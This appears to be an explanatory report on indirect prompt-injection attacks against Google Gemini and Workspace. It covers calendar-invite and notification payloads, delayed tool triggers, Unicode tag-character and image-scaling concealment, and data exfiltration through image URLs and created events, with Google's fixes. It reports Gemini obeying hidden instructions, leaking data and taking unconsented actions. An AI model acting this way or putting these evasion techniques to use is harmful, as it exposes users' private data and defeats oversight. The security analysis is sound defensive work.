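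The change to retrieval matters more for customers of Gemini Enterprise, and the public knows very little about it. Levi told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Noma did not know whether Google had cleaned up the retrieved content, changed how the system parses it or restructured the retrieval process. Yet Noma wrote in its report that the fix "addresses the core issue of instruction/content confusion". It is hard to see how Noma could be sure of that without knowing what Google had done. Noma could at most have tested whether its own attack still worked, and the press accounts do not mention a retest. Ticong's description of Google tightening the system "to block hidden instructions" is also more specific than the evidence supports.

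It is also unclear whether Google started filtering images out of Gemini Enterprise's answers. If Google changed only the retrieval step, a new payload that got past those changes could still leak company data through an image.

Google's release notes for Gemini Enterprise from June to December 2025 contain no entry about the GeminiJack repair. Google sometimes uses these notes for security notices. In February 2026, it published one about an unrelated flaw in how the product managed storage, in which it gave an official vulnerability number, described the possible harm and said customers did not need to do anything. In the notes for 15 September 2025, Google announced support for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and responses, but administrators have to enable it, and the notes do not link it to GeminiJack.

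AI Agent Index's *Gemini Enterprise*, an entry in a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, lists GeminiJack as a known vulnerability but records no third-party testing or audits of the product. The evidence that the repair works therefore consists of statements from Google and Noma and the absence of any published attack that gets around it.

*Vertex AI Search*, another post on Google's developer forum, provides a little outside evidence about the separation. A customer named Matt says he built a search app outside Gemini Enterprise and connected it to four Workspace sources. Calendar and Groups returned results, but Drive and Gmail returned nothing and produced no error message. The post is undated but refers to a similar complaint from October 2025. Google could have caused this by cutting Drive and Gmail off from Vertex AI Search as part of the repair, but a faulty configuration would look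 the same, and Matt was still asking Google for an explanation. The post does show that the separation did not remove all Workspace data from Vertex AI Search. Matt's app could still search Calendar, where strangers can often add text, and he had switched on AI-written answers.

Google has since reorganised the products again. SiliconANGLE's *Google puts Gemini Enterprise at the heart of the new agentic taskforce* (2026) reports that Google announced a major revamp of Gemini Enterprise on 22 April 2026. ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment* reports that Google brought its Vertex AI services together at the same time. The reports of a complete separation date from December 2025 and describe products that Google no longer sells in that form, though Google has not necessarily undone the separation.

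## How were calendar invitations used to take data through Gemini?

Gemini can find calendar events by date, so an invitation does not have to match the victim's question as closely as GeminiJack's document did. In August 2025, Nassi and colleagues showed that an invitation could make Gemini open a web page whose address contained the victim's data. In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that an invitation could make Gemini write the data into a new calendar event.

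The August study covers 14 scenarios against the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. The researchers attacked only their own accounts. Not every scenario was a new demonstration. For one, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, the paper relies on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It describes another, a self-spreading email worm, as something an attacker could build from the email theft. In the best-known demonstrations, invitations made Gemini open an apartment's windows, start its boiler and turn on its lights.

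### How an event title became an instruction

The central model in these assistants, which the paper calls the orchestrator, plans the steps needed to answer a request and calls separate agents to carry them out. Each agent has its own tools. The Calendar agent, for example, can list, create, change and delete events. When the researchers ran their tests, the orchestrator was a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old.

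Google allowed only the orchestrator to start an agent, so the Calendar agent could not call the Google Home agent itself. Each agent also kept its working context private and passed only its output to the orchestrator.

When a user asks about upcoming events, the Calendar agent returns a list that includes each event's title. An attacker can add text to that list by sending the user an invitation. The researchers wrote titles that imitated the end of the list and continued with what looked like new instructions from the user, which the orchestrator could mistake for a real request.

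According to *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), a report from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, Google already stopped injected instructions from immediately activating an unrelated agent. The researchers got around this with delayed tool invocation, a technique Rehberger had published. The payload instructed Gemini to wait and act only when the user next said something like "thanks". By then the poisoned title was part of the conversation, which Gemini takes into account each time it replies. When the user thanked Gemini, the condition was met, and the action seemed to follow from something the user had said.

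The attacker does not have to guess the victim's exact reply. In a test that deleted a calendar event, almost any English word worked as the trigger. The payload's effect normally ends with the conversation, but it can last longer if the payload changes Gemini's long-term memory.

A long, peculiar event title might alert the victim if it appeared on the screen. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* describes how an attacker could avoid this. The list of events shows only the five most recent and puts the rest behind a "Show more" button. An attacker could therefore send six invitations with the payload only in the last. Gemini reads all six, but the victim would see five ordinary events unless they pressed the button. However, a sudden batch of meetings from one sender may look odd to anyone who checks their calendar.

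### What reached the attacker

To steal meeting titles, the researchers sent two invitations containing instructions for Gemini. The first instruction was to include a web address in its answer, with the names of the day's events written into the address. The second was to open that address once the user said thanks. On Android phones, Gemini's Utilities agent can open pages in the browser. When the browser requested the page, the receiving server logged the titles of six meetings.

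The email theft needed only one message, with the payload in its subject line. When the victim asked about their email, Gemini listed some recent messages and put the subject line of one from a particular sender into a web address. It again opened the address after the victim next said "thanks". The request contained one subject line and no message text, though Nassi and colleagues call this exfiltration of the user's emails. A subject line can still be valuable, since some services put login codes there.

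Finding the victim's location took less effort, because Gemini did not have to read anything private. When a phone opens a web page, the server receives the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection. The researchers used this address to estimate where the phone was. On their rating scale, this kind of result counts as accurate to a neighbourhood or town. Opening the page could also start downloading a file to the phone.

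All three attacks sent the data out through the phone's browser, so the kind of filter that would have stopped GeminiJack's image would not have affected them. They worked only on Android.

The study provides less evidence about shared files, and none of the three thefts started with one. The paper lists shared documents as a third way to deliver a payload. Its summary table gives a Google Doc as the route for several scenarios, but its text says those demonstrations used the title of an invitation. On their project page, Nassi, Cohen and Yair write that the title of a Google Doc can also carry a payload. They also write that they demonstrated all the attacks with a simple invitation, although the email theft used an email.

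### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues argue that the industry underestimates these attacks, so they rated each one formally. They adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber threats to cars. The likelihood combines the user-interaction score with five others on the same scale, and higher scores again mean an easier attack:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

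The email theft scores as follows, first as the researchers carried it out and then with the defences they propose.

| Factor | As demonstrated | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop or phone | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing graduate or hacker | 1: an AI specialist with a doctorate |
| Opportunity | 3: at any time | 3: at any time |
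| Knowledge | 2: the victim's email address | 0: how the assistant's defences work inside |
| Preparation time | 3: less than a day | 0: several months |
| User interaction | 2: a common question | 2: a common question |
| **Mean** | **2.5: "very likely"** | **1.17: "unlikely"** |

The researchers rate the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage on a five-step scale from negligible to critical, and use the highest of the four ratings as the impact. The email theft does negligible financial, operational and safety damage, but stolen emails are rated as critical privacy damage, so the impact is critical. An average of the four ratings would have been lower.

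A matrix then combines likelihood and impact. The columns below are the ones that apply to the three thefts.

| Likelihood (mean score) | Moderate impact (location) | Severe impact (meetings) | Critical impact (emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to 2.4) | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to 1.8) | Medium | High | High |
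| Unlikely (0.6 to 1.2) | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Low | Low |

The email theft is very likely and has a critical impact, so its risk is critical. The risk is very high for stealing meetings and high for finding the location.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but only ten of the 14 scenarios they list, or 71%, fall in that range. They may have counted the Zoom attack, which streamed the victim's video, once for each of its two delivery routes, which would make 11 out of 15. The difference is too small to affect their argument.

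The researchers propose separating the agents' contexts, checking inputs and outputs against fixed rules, and limiting how many agents or tools one request can start. The assistant would also ask for the user's approval before acting on outside content. It would work out its response with and without that content and treat any difference in the planned actions as a warning. With these defences in place, the researchers rate no scenario above medium risk. They rate the email and meeting thefts as medium and the location attack as low.

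The researchers assigned all of these scores themselves, and some of the results are close to a boundary. If any factor in the email theft scored one point less, the mean would fall to 2.33 and the risk from critical to very high. A less common trigger, such as a question about recent documents, would have that effect. With the defences in place, one more point would raise the mean from 1.17 to 1.33 and put the email theft back at high. The second column of scores is an estimate of how hard the defences would be to defeat, as the researchers did not build the defences and attack them.

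The label "very likely" can also mislead, because the scores do not give the chance that a given user will become a victim. The six factors measure how easily someone could attempt the attack, not how often Gemini follows the payload's instructions or how many people want to steal a particular person's mail. The scores do support the claim that an ordinary attacker could try this with a laptop and an email address, which many in the industry had doubted.

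### Google's reply

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025 through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP), which grades and pays for reports of security flaws. They also contacted Google employees directly. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes, and the two sides met by video on 6 March. On 26 June, Google asked the researchers to include its response in their paper.

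In that response, Google describes the attack techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded videos of attacks on live products and sent them to Google. Google also says it moved several teams onto the problem and sped up defences already in progress. The defences it lists are more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter checks on web addresses and a content classifier, which is a separate model that inspects retrieved items for malicious instructions.

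Google says these defences reached all users before the study came out. It tested them by rerunning the researchers' original attacks along with many variations, and says this confirmed that the defences were robust, but it gives no figures. Nassi and colleagues add that the defences Google described publicly in June were absent or ineffective when the experiments were done.

### Miggo's attack and the new event

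Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes an attack in which the attacker sent an invitation with instructions for Gemini in the event's description. The attack did not need a web page, an image or a link. The instructions had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini read the relevant events, including the attacker's description, and followed the instructions in it.

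Gemini summarised the victim's meetings for a chosen day, including private ones. It then created a new event with a bland title, put the summary in the description, and told the victim that the time was free. According to Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026), the summary could include meeting titles, times and attendees, and possibly the names of internal projects.

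The attacker could get the data by opening the new event and reading it, so the victim's device did not have to send the attacker anything. An event description can also hold much more than the six meeting titles that Nassi and colleagues fitted into a web address.

This method works only if the attacker can see the new event. Miggo writes that the event was visible to the attacker in "many enterprise calendar configurations", while SiliconANGLE (2026) says "some". Neither gives a number or names the settings. Malwarebytes explains that someone else in the organisation, or anyone with the invite link, could read the event. The attack therefore looks most dangerous when the attacker is a colleague, a contractor with a company account, or an outsider who has taken over an employee's account. A stranger could send the invitation but might not be able to read the new event.

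Miggo calls the flaw an authorization bypass. Gemini had permission to read the private meetings because it was working for the victim. The privacy controls failed when Gemini copied the meetings' details into an event that other people could open. Calendar did not treat the new event as private because it looked like one the victim had created.

Nassi and colleagues had already made Gemini add events to a victim's calendar. They were thinking of missed appointments and fake meetings, so they rated the privacy damage as negligible and the overall risk as medium. Miggo used the same ability to steal meeting details. On Nassi and colleagues' scale, such a theft is severe, and with the same likelihood the overall risk would have been very high. Their method rates one outcome at a time, so it can easily leave out what a harmless-looking tool makes possible when Gemini can also read private data.

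The victim had some chance of spotting the theft, because the new event stayed on their own calendar. Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* also describes a confirmation notification with an Undo button. But Undo removes the event only after it has been created, and someone else may have read it by then.

### Why the detector missed it

Google was already using a separate language model to look for malicious prompts when Miggo carried out its attack. Miggo says this failed because the payload sounded like a normal request. People ask assistants to summarise their day and create calendar events. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* also attributes the attack's success to instructions that any user might have given.

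The invitation titles that Nassi and colleagues used were much easier to recognise as attacks than Miggo's payload. They imitated the markers around the calendar data, gave Gemini a strange role to play and included text that looked like commands to its tools, all of which a detector can learn to spot. Miggo's payload was mostly plain English. It was harmful because of who had written it and where the summary would go, which a detector cannot tell from the wording alone.

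Miggo contrasts this attack with database attacks, which often contain strings of code that security software can recognise and block. Polite English sentences contain no such strings, and blocking every text that mentions a summary or a new meeting would make the assistant useless for managing a calendar.

This argument is convincing for filters that look for particular words, but Google's detector was itself a language model and could in principle have taken context into account. Event descriptions rarely contain instructions, even polite ones, for what an assistant should do after someone asks it a question. A detector that was told the text came from an outsider's invitation could have flagged any such instruction as suspicious. Google has not explained why its detector let this one through, so it is unclear whether the detector lacked that information or misclassified the text.

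Miggo recommends software that tracks where data came from and limits what the assistant may do with it. Among other defences, Nassi and colleagues proposed that when one request makes an agent use several tools, the user should have to approve each one after the first. In this case, Gemini could still have read the calendar, but it would have had to ask before creating the event. A victim who had only asked about Saturday would have had good reason to refuse.

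Google had announced broader confirmations in June 2025, yet Gemini created Miggo's event without the victim noticing anything. Google may still have been introducing its new defences when Miggo ran the test. Miggo gives no date for it, but the payload names Saturday 19 July, and 19 July was a Saturday in 2025, so the test probably took place around then. Or Google may not have considered creating an event sensitive enough to need approval. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it before Miggo published, but neither company has described the fix in detail.

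### A later route through phone notifications

Calendar's invitation settings don't protect against attacks sent by text message. In June 2026, SafeBreach published an attack that delivered its payload through notifications on Android phones. Gemini's Utilities agent can read notifications aloud, including text written by the message's sender. The attacker only had to make a notification appear on the victim's phone, which they could do through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or other messaging apps.

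Because of Google's earlier fixes, Gemini refused all of SafeBreach's attempts to use the old form of delayed tool invocation. The researcher found by trial and error that Gemini would still act if it had just asked the user for permission and the user had said yes. The new payload therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the victim would not hear or understand, then ask a harmless question that the victim would answer. The victim's "yes" counted as consent to the hidden request. The method especially suited voice conversations, because Gemini turns the microphone on after asking a question and many people listen without looking at the screen.

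This brought back most of what the invitations had done, including control of home devices, Zoom streaming and finding the victim's location. For the first time, SafeBreach could also change Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read out the victim's recent messages. SafeBreach does not list the theft of emails and meeting titles among its results. Google had also started refusing to open unfamiliar web addresses and addresses with added parameters, a common way to attach data to a request.

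The notification attack suggests that the lower risk ratings in the earlier study were optimistic. Nassi and colleagues had assumed that defeating a good set of defences would require a cluster of processors and inside knowledge of how the defences worked, but SafeBreach got past Google's actual defences by experimenting from the outside. This does not refute the ratings, because Google's defences were not identical to the set in the paper.

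SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, the same month the invitation study came out and less than two months after Google's statement about its new defences. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attack. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its own servers and that researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside their tests.

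## How are instructions hidden from people but readable by Gemini?

When a person opens a file, software draws a page with colours, font sizes and a layout. A language model instead receives text extracted from the file, which often includes parts that the page does not show. An attacker can therefore hide instructions from people by making them invisible on the page but leaving them in the text.

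A zero-click attack doesn't always need hidden instructions. The hotel clerk never opened the supplier's document, so the white paragraph would have worked just as well in black. Hiding the instructions helps when someone is likely to look at the text, such as an email near the top of the inbox or a calendar event title. It also makes it harder for the victim to work out afterwards why Gemini behaved strangely.

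### White text and tiny text

An attacker can hide instructions by writing them in white text on a white page. Website owners used the same trick about 25 years ago to influence search engines, as Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. In an email, an attacker can also set the font size to zero.

On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration of an attack on Gmail, described in *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025). The attacker's email contained instructions to Gemini in invisible type. When the recipient opened the email and clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini summarised the visible text, then added a security warning, seemingly from Google, that the recipient's Gmail password was compromised, with a phone number to call.

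According to Figueroa, Gemini received the email's raw HTML, the code that holds both the words and their styling, so it received the payload too. The payload was inside a tag that made it look like an administrator's instruction. Figueroa believes this led Gemini to prioritize the payload, but doesn't report comparing it with the same text outside the tag.

The demonstration showed a user being deceived, but no data being stolen. The attacker could get a password only if the victim called the number and revealed their password. 0DIN's disclosure record, *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), rates the severity as medium and describes a slightly different trigger, in which the victim asks for a summary of their unread emails. That version is closer to zero-click, because the victim doesn't have to choose the attacker's message. Google told SecurityWeek that it had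 seen no evidence of anyone using this method in attacks (Kovacs, *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*).

Figueroa recommends removing or neutralising invisible text before it reaches the model. Zero-size and fully transparent text is easy to detect. Text hidden by its colour is harder to detect, because white text is readable on a dark banner and an attacker can use very pale grey instead of white. A reliable filter would have to compare the colour of each piece of text with its background.

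Text can also be visible to people but hidden from Gemini. LayerX, a browser security company, built a web page with a custom font that showed visitors dangerous instructions while the underlying text looked like video game fan fiction. In December 2025, Gemini and ten other assistants missed the visible instructions and said the page was safe.

### Places where people rarely look

Some payloads are in ordinary type but in a part of the file that few people open. Martin and Yeung put theirs in speaker notes, which an audience never sees and a colleague editing the slides may not scroll down to. Nassi and colleagues similarly hid theirs behind the "Show more" button in Gemini's list of calendar events. Comments in Docs would not work because the Gemini app cannot read them.

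When Gemini reads a message aloud, an attacker can include text that the listener won't hear. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026) explains that SafeBreach's notification attack hid text in links, whose contents Gemini did not speak. The other version of the attack put the sensitive request in a language the victim could not read. The article gives the example of a Chinese speaker on holiday in Thailand, who might dismiss a line of Thai as garbled text and agree to the harmless question beside it.

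### Unicode tag characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, contains a block of "tag characters" that most software doesn't display. They mirror the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, and each tag character's number is the original character's number plus hexadecimal E0000. For example, the letter "A" is U+0041, so its tag counterpart is U+E0041.

| | Ordinary letter | Tag counterpart |
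|---|---|---|
| Number in Unicode | U+0041 | U+E0041 |
| Bytes in a UTF-8 file | 41 | F3 A0 81 81 |
| What the screen shows | A | Nothing |
| What the tokeniser receives | The character U+0041 | The character U+E0041 |

The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens for the model, works from the stored characters, not from what appears on the screen. In *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, Rashidi (2026) describes how display software silently drops a character it has no shape for, while the tokeniser passes on any valid Unicode. The model may then read a run of tag characters as the words they mirror. A person who copies a sentence containing tag characters into another document usually copies them too.

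Riley Goodside demonstrated the effect on a language model in January 2024, according to Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*. Researchers now call it ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags copy. Rehberger, whose delayed-trigger technique the invitation attacks borrowed, reported it to Google on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. He writes in *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, on his blog Embrace The Red, that models were less capable then, but that Gemini has frequently followed such instructions since version 2.5. In August 2025, he used invisible text in a software bug report to make Jules, Google's coding agent, add a function to a program and run it.

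FireTail, another security company, tested the method on Gemini's access to Workspace and reported the results to Google on 18 September 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Cyber Security News describes a harmless preliminary test in which the visible text was a request for five random words, but Gemini replied with the company's name.

The calendar test is the most relevant to shared items. The researcher, Viktor Markopoulos, sent an invitation whose title appeared on the victim's calendar as "Meeting" but continued in hidden tag characters, which led Gemini to tell the victim that the meeting was optional. FireTail's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* reports that hidden text could also replace the description, the meeting link and the organiser's name and address in Gemini's account of the event. The victim did not have to accept the invitation for this to work.

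This test changed what Gemini said about an event. A false organiser and link could lead someone into a fraudulent meeting, but FireTail did not show Gemini sending private data anywhere. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* also describes a test in which an invisible instruction made Gemini recommend a potentially malicious website selling discounted phones. It also reports FireTail's warning that hidden commands in emails could make Gemini search an inbox for sensitive information. That is plausible, because Nassi and colleagues had already stolen email subject lines with a payload that used no tag characters. Google declined to treat FireTail's finding as a security flaw.

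Some news articles confused tag characters with white or tiny text. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes Markopoulos's payload as white type in size zero, and Android Authority gives the smallest available font as an example. Tag characters are invisible in any size or colour, so a filter that looks for suspicious styling would miss them.

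### Which assistants follow tag characters?

FireTail tested six assistants and found three vulnerable. A larger set of results comes from *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026), a project to help teachers catch students who paste their assignments into a chatbot. The researchers added an invisible request to ordinary assignments that asked the model to end its answer with a fixed code. They ran 12 trials per model, up to 31 July 2026, and combined their measurements with earlier published findings.

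| Assistant or model family | Infopackets on FireTail's tests, 2025 | Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Versions 1.5 to 3.x Pro complied in every trial |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Grok 4 Fast complied in every trial |
| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | V3 and V3.1 complied in a minority of trials |
| Claude | Not vulnerable | Versions 3 to 4 complied in every trial |
| ChatGPT | Not vulnerable | GPT-5 never complied; GPT-4 models did |
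| Microsoft Copilot | Not vulnerable | Not tested |

The results agree for Gemini but not for Claude. Infopackets says Claude resisted because its input was filtered, but Aiersilan and colleagues found that tag characters reached the Claude models unfiltered. They also note that a model gives the same normal-looking answer whether it never receives the hidden text or receives it and ignores it, so FireTail may have mistaken Claude's refusal to follow the hidden text for filtering.

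Anthropic's products have also changed. Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* that on 10 February 2026 the coding agent Claude Code began consistently detecting invisible characters and refusing to follow them, though the Claude website did not. When Aiersilan and colleagues later tried Claude Opus 5, it told the user that the message contained hidden instructions, summarised them and did not carry them out. Such a warning may be more useful than silent removal, because the user learns that someone has tampered with the text.

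On 5 August 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues tested two newer Gemini models through Google's developer interface. Without a defence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each followed the hidden request in all six trials. When the visible text warned the model to ignore injected instructions, or marked the assignment as data, 3.1 Pro complied in one of 11 trials and 3.6 Flash in none of ten.

In all these trials, the text was part of the user's message, whereas Gemini in Workspace receives a stranger's document as retrieved material. If Google surrounds that material with a similar warning, Gemini may comply much less often. The hidden request was also harmless, so a model had little reason to refuse it. The study is good evidence that Gemini can still read tag characters, but weak evidence of how often a data-theft attack would work.

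### Encoded text

An attacker can also hide a payload in a code that the model must decipher. For example, one invisible character can stand for 0 and another for 1. The letter "A" is 01000001 in binary, so it becomes eight invisible characters. Tag characters take only one character per letter, and many models read them without being told how.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested both methods on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using trivia questions with a different answer hidden in the text. Models complied much more often when they could run code, because they could write a short program to decode the characters. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0.8% to 49.2%. These averages include trials in which the system's instructions explained the encoding or pointed out the characters. Without such hints, models complied at most 1.1% of the time when they could not run code, and between 0%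 and 11% of the time when they could. A stranger who can only share a document normally has to work without these hints.

Graves's figures for Claude 4 models without hints are low, while Aiersilan and colleagues found perfect compliance. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap. Graves counted a success only if the model gave the hidden answer and left out the visible one, while Aiersilan and colleagues accepted the hidden code at the end of an otherwise normal answer. Aiersilan and colleagues' test is closer to the attacks on Workspace, because a data thief also wants the victim to receive a normal answer.

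An August 2026 attack on Grok, xAI's assistant, shows a theft, which neither study does. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes instructions that arrived as encrypted text. Grok decrypted them in its own code-running environment and leaked users' full chat histories. The attack still worked when Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) appeared, two months after xAI had learned of it. Encrypted text can be visible on the page, where it looks like gibberish. A filter checking the incoming text finds no recognisable instruction, because the instruction becomes readable only after the model decrypts it. The attack targeted a different assistant, so it does not establish that Gemini in Workspace would do the same.

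### Images that change when they shrink

AI systems often shrink large images before passing them to a model. The security company Trail of Bits used this step to reveal text that was not visible at full size (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025).

When software shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel from several old ones. One common method, bicubic interpolation, uses a four-by-four block of pixels and gives some more weight than others. Trail of Bits adjusted the most heavily weighted pixels in the dark parts of a picture. The changes were hard to notice at full size, but in the smaller version the dark background turned red and black lettering stood out against it. The attacker has to know which shrinking method the target uses, so the researchers first sent test patterns such as chequerboards to identify it.

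The technique worked on the Gemini web interface, Google Assistant on Android, Google's developer tools and Gemini CLI, which runs from the command line. Trail of Bits describes data theft only for Gemini CLI. In that attack, an image made the assistant collect information from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. This worked only if the user had uploaded the image and connected Zapier, an automation service, in a configuration that approved every action without asking.

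That makes it a less likely route for a shared Workspace file, especially because the Gemini app cannot read images inside Docs or Gmail. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model receives. It considers asking users to confirm sensitive actions a stronger defence, since that would also help against payloads that don't involve images.

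### Has Google started removing hidden text?

Google has not announced that it removes tag characters or other hidden text from what Gemini reads. The five defences it listed in June 2025 did not include this step, and *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a newer account from Google, does not mention it either. Gavish does say that Google can respond to urgent threats with simple pattern-matching rules, so Google could already use one to delete every tag character.

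Google could remove the characters at several points:

- **When Gmail, Calendar or Docs saves an item.** This would also alter the copy that people see. Aiersilan and colleagues found that Gmail and Google Docs both preserved a hidden message intact, so neither seems to do this.
- **When Workspace prepares an item for Gemini.** The original would stay unchanged. Nobody has published a recent test of whether Google does it.
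- **When text reaches the model's developer interface.** A filter here would also protect other companies' applications. The August 2026 tests show that it was missing for the two Gemini models, and a few repeat trials on the Gemini website gave the same results.

The evidence therefore suggests that Google had not adopted a general filter by August 2026, though it may protect Workspace content separately. The published accounts of FireTail's invitation test date from 2025, so repeating the test would help to settle whether Google now protects Calendar content.

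### What filtering can and cannot do

Aiersilan and colleagues note that a programmer can remove tag characters with one line of code. The main drawback is that this breaks a few emoji that use the characters legitimately. The flag of Scotland, for instance, is encoded as a black flag followed by five invisible tag letters and an end marker, so deleting the tags leaves a plain black flag.

That seems a minor loss if Google filters only the copy that Gemini reads, since the Scottish flag would still appear in the user's document. A more selective filter could avoid it. Rehberger built a scanner that alerts on more than ten tag characters in a row or more than 100 scattered through a file, so a single flag, which has six, would not trigger it. When Rehberger scanned two collections of add-ons for AI agents, most of the invisible characters came from ordinary emoji and none formed a malicious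 instruction.

Other invisible characters are harder to remove safely. Graves warns that deleting all zero-width characters would damage many combined emoji and some Indian scripts, which use them to control how letters join. Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which change the appearance of the character before them, according to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025). Each selector can represent one of the 256 values of a byte, so an attacker can encode any data with them, as Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* explains. In January 2026, FireTail (2026) hid instructions behind a normal-looking emoji and found that Gemini and Grok followed them, while ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. A filter that removes only tag characters would not stop these methods.

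Filtering tag characters could still help against ordinary fraud. Microsoft (2026) found them in a high-volume phishing campaign, where they apparently served a purpose other than instructing an AI model.

Hidden text also gives defenders a clue, because people seldom have an honest reason to put several English sentences in invisible characters. Software could therefore treat a long hidden passage as suspicious without analyzing its meaning. Even a perfect filter for hidden text would miss visible payloads such as Miggo's.

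## How does the data get out, and what did Google change in how answers are displayed?

The attacker gains nothing until the data leaves the victim's account. In the published attacks on Google's products, it has usually left through an image that loads automatically, a link the user clicks or a tool that opens web pages. Google has responded to each differently, and some of its changes are much stronger than others.

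### Images that load by themselves

Chatbots usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. A model can use it to bold a word, or to insert a picture by writing a caption and a web address between certain punctuation marks. The chat page converts the notation to HTML, and the browser fetches the picture, as in the hotel clerk example. A model that follows a payload can therefore send a stranger a message by writing one line of text.

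Rehberger demonstrated this in 2023 on Google's chatbot, then called Bard, just after Google gave it access to users' Drive, Docs and Gmail. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a Google Doc whose payload made Bard copy the first 20 words of the user's conversation into an image's address.

Bard was partly protected by a Content Security Policy, a list of sources from which the browser may load content. Rehberger's own server was not on the list, but any address ending in google.com was allowed. Google's Apps Script service lets anyone publish small programs at such an address, so Rehberger published one that logged every request in a document. When the browser requested the picture, the program recorded the entire address, including the words from the conversation, as Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* explains.

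Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a month later that the problem was fixed. Google had not changed the list, and Bard still displayed images. Rehberger guessed that Google was now filtering out image addresses with data inserted into them.

### How much text fits in a web address

A web address can end with a question mark followed by extra information for the server, called parameters. A shop's website might use them to send a customer's search terms. In the hotel example, the supplier's image address could end in `?q=Rival+caterer+quoted+4200`.

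Addresses can't contain spaces, so the software writes each one as a plus sign or as the code %20. RFC 9110, the technical standard for web requests, recommends that software accept addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. If the server's name and the other fixed parts take up 100 of those, 7,900 remain for stolen text. An average English word has about five letters, so with a plus sign after it a word takes six characters:

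7,900 / 6 ≈ 1,300 words

| Text | Space it takes in the address | Amount that fits in one request |
|---|---|---|
| English, with spaces as plus signs | 6 characters per word | About 1,300 words |
| English, with spaces as %20 | 8 characters per word | About 990 words |
| Chinese | 9 characters per Chinese character | About 880 Chinese characters |

Chinese takes more room because each character is three bytes long and each byte takes up three characters in the address. Commas and other punctuation also expand, so the real totals would be a little lower.

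One request can therefore hold two or three pages of English, which is consistent with Noma's report of stealing long emails through GeminiJack. An attacker who runs the receiving server can also set it to accept longer addresses. The tighter limit is probably how long an address the model can write out without errors.

An attacker can also use several images. In a 2024 attack on AI Studio, Google's site for developers to try out its models, the payload asked for one image per uploaded file, each with a 60-word summary of that file in its address. The attacker would get the gist of every file instead of the full text of one. Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio* shows that the images could be transparent and one pixel wide, so the user would not see them.

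### The same leak in one product after another

Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads, still had the same weakness after Google fixed Bard. In Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, Rehberger imagines a customer who can edit only her own entry in a company's customer list and puts a payload in it. When an employee asked NotebookLM to show that customer, the answer included an image whose URL contained the email address and code of the customer in the row above.

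In a second test, the payload took sales figures for the United States and Germany from a separate document. An outsider who controlled one cell of one file could thus obtain data from the user's other uploaded files. The payload also contained the image code in fragments, with instructions for NotebookLM to join them, so a filter searching the document for a complete image address would have found nothing.

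Rehberger reported this to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed the flaw but had not fixed it when Rehberger published it in April 2024, 132 days after his report. The attack had become less reliable by then but still worked. Willison reports in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* that Google deployed a fix on 18 April, a few days after publication. Rehberger had advised Google to stop displaying both images and clickable links that lead to arbitrary websites. The fix Willison describes dealt with the images.

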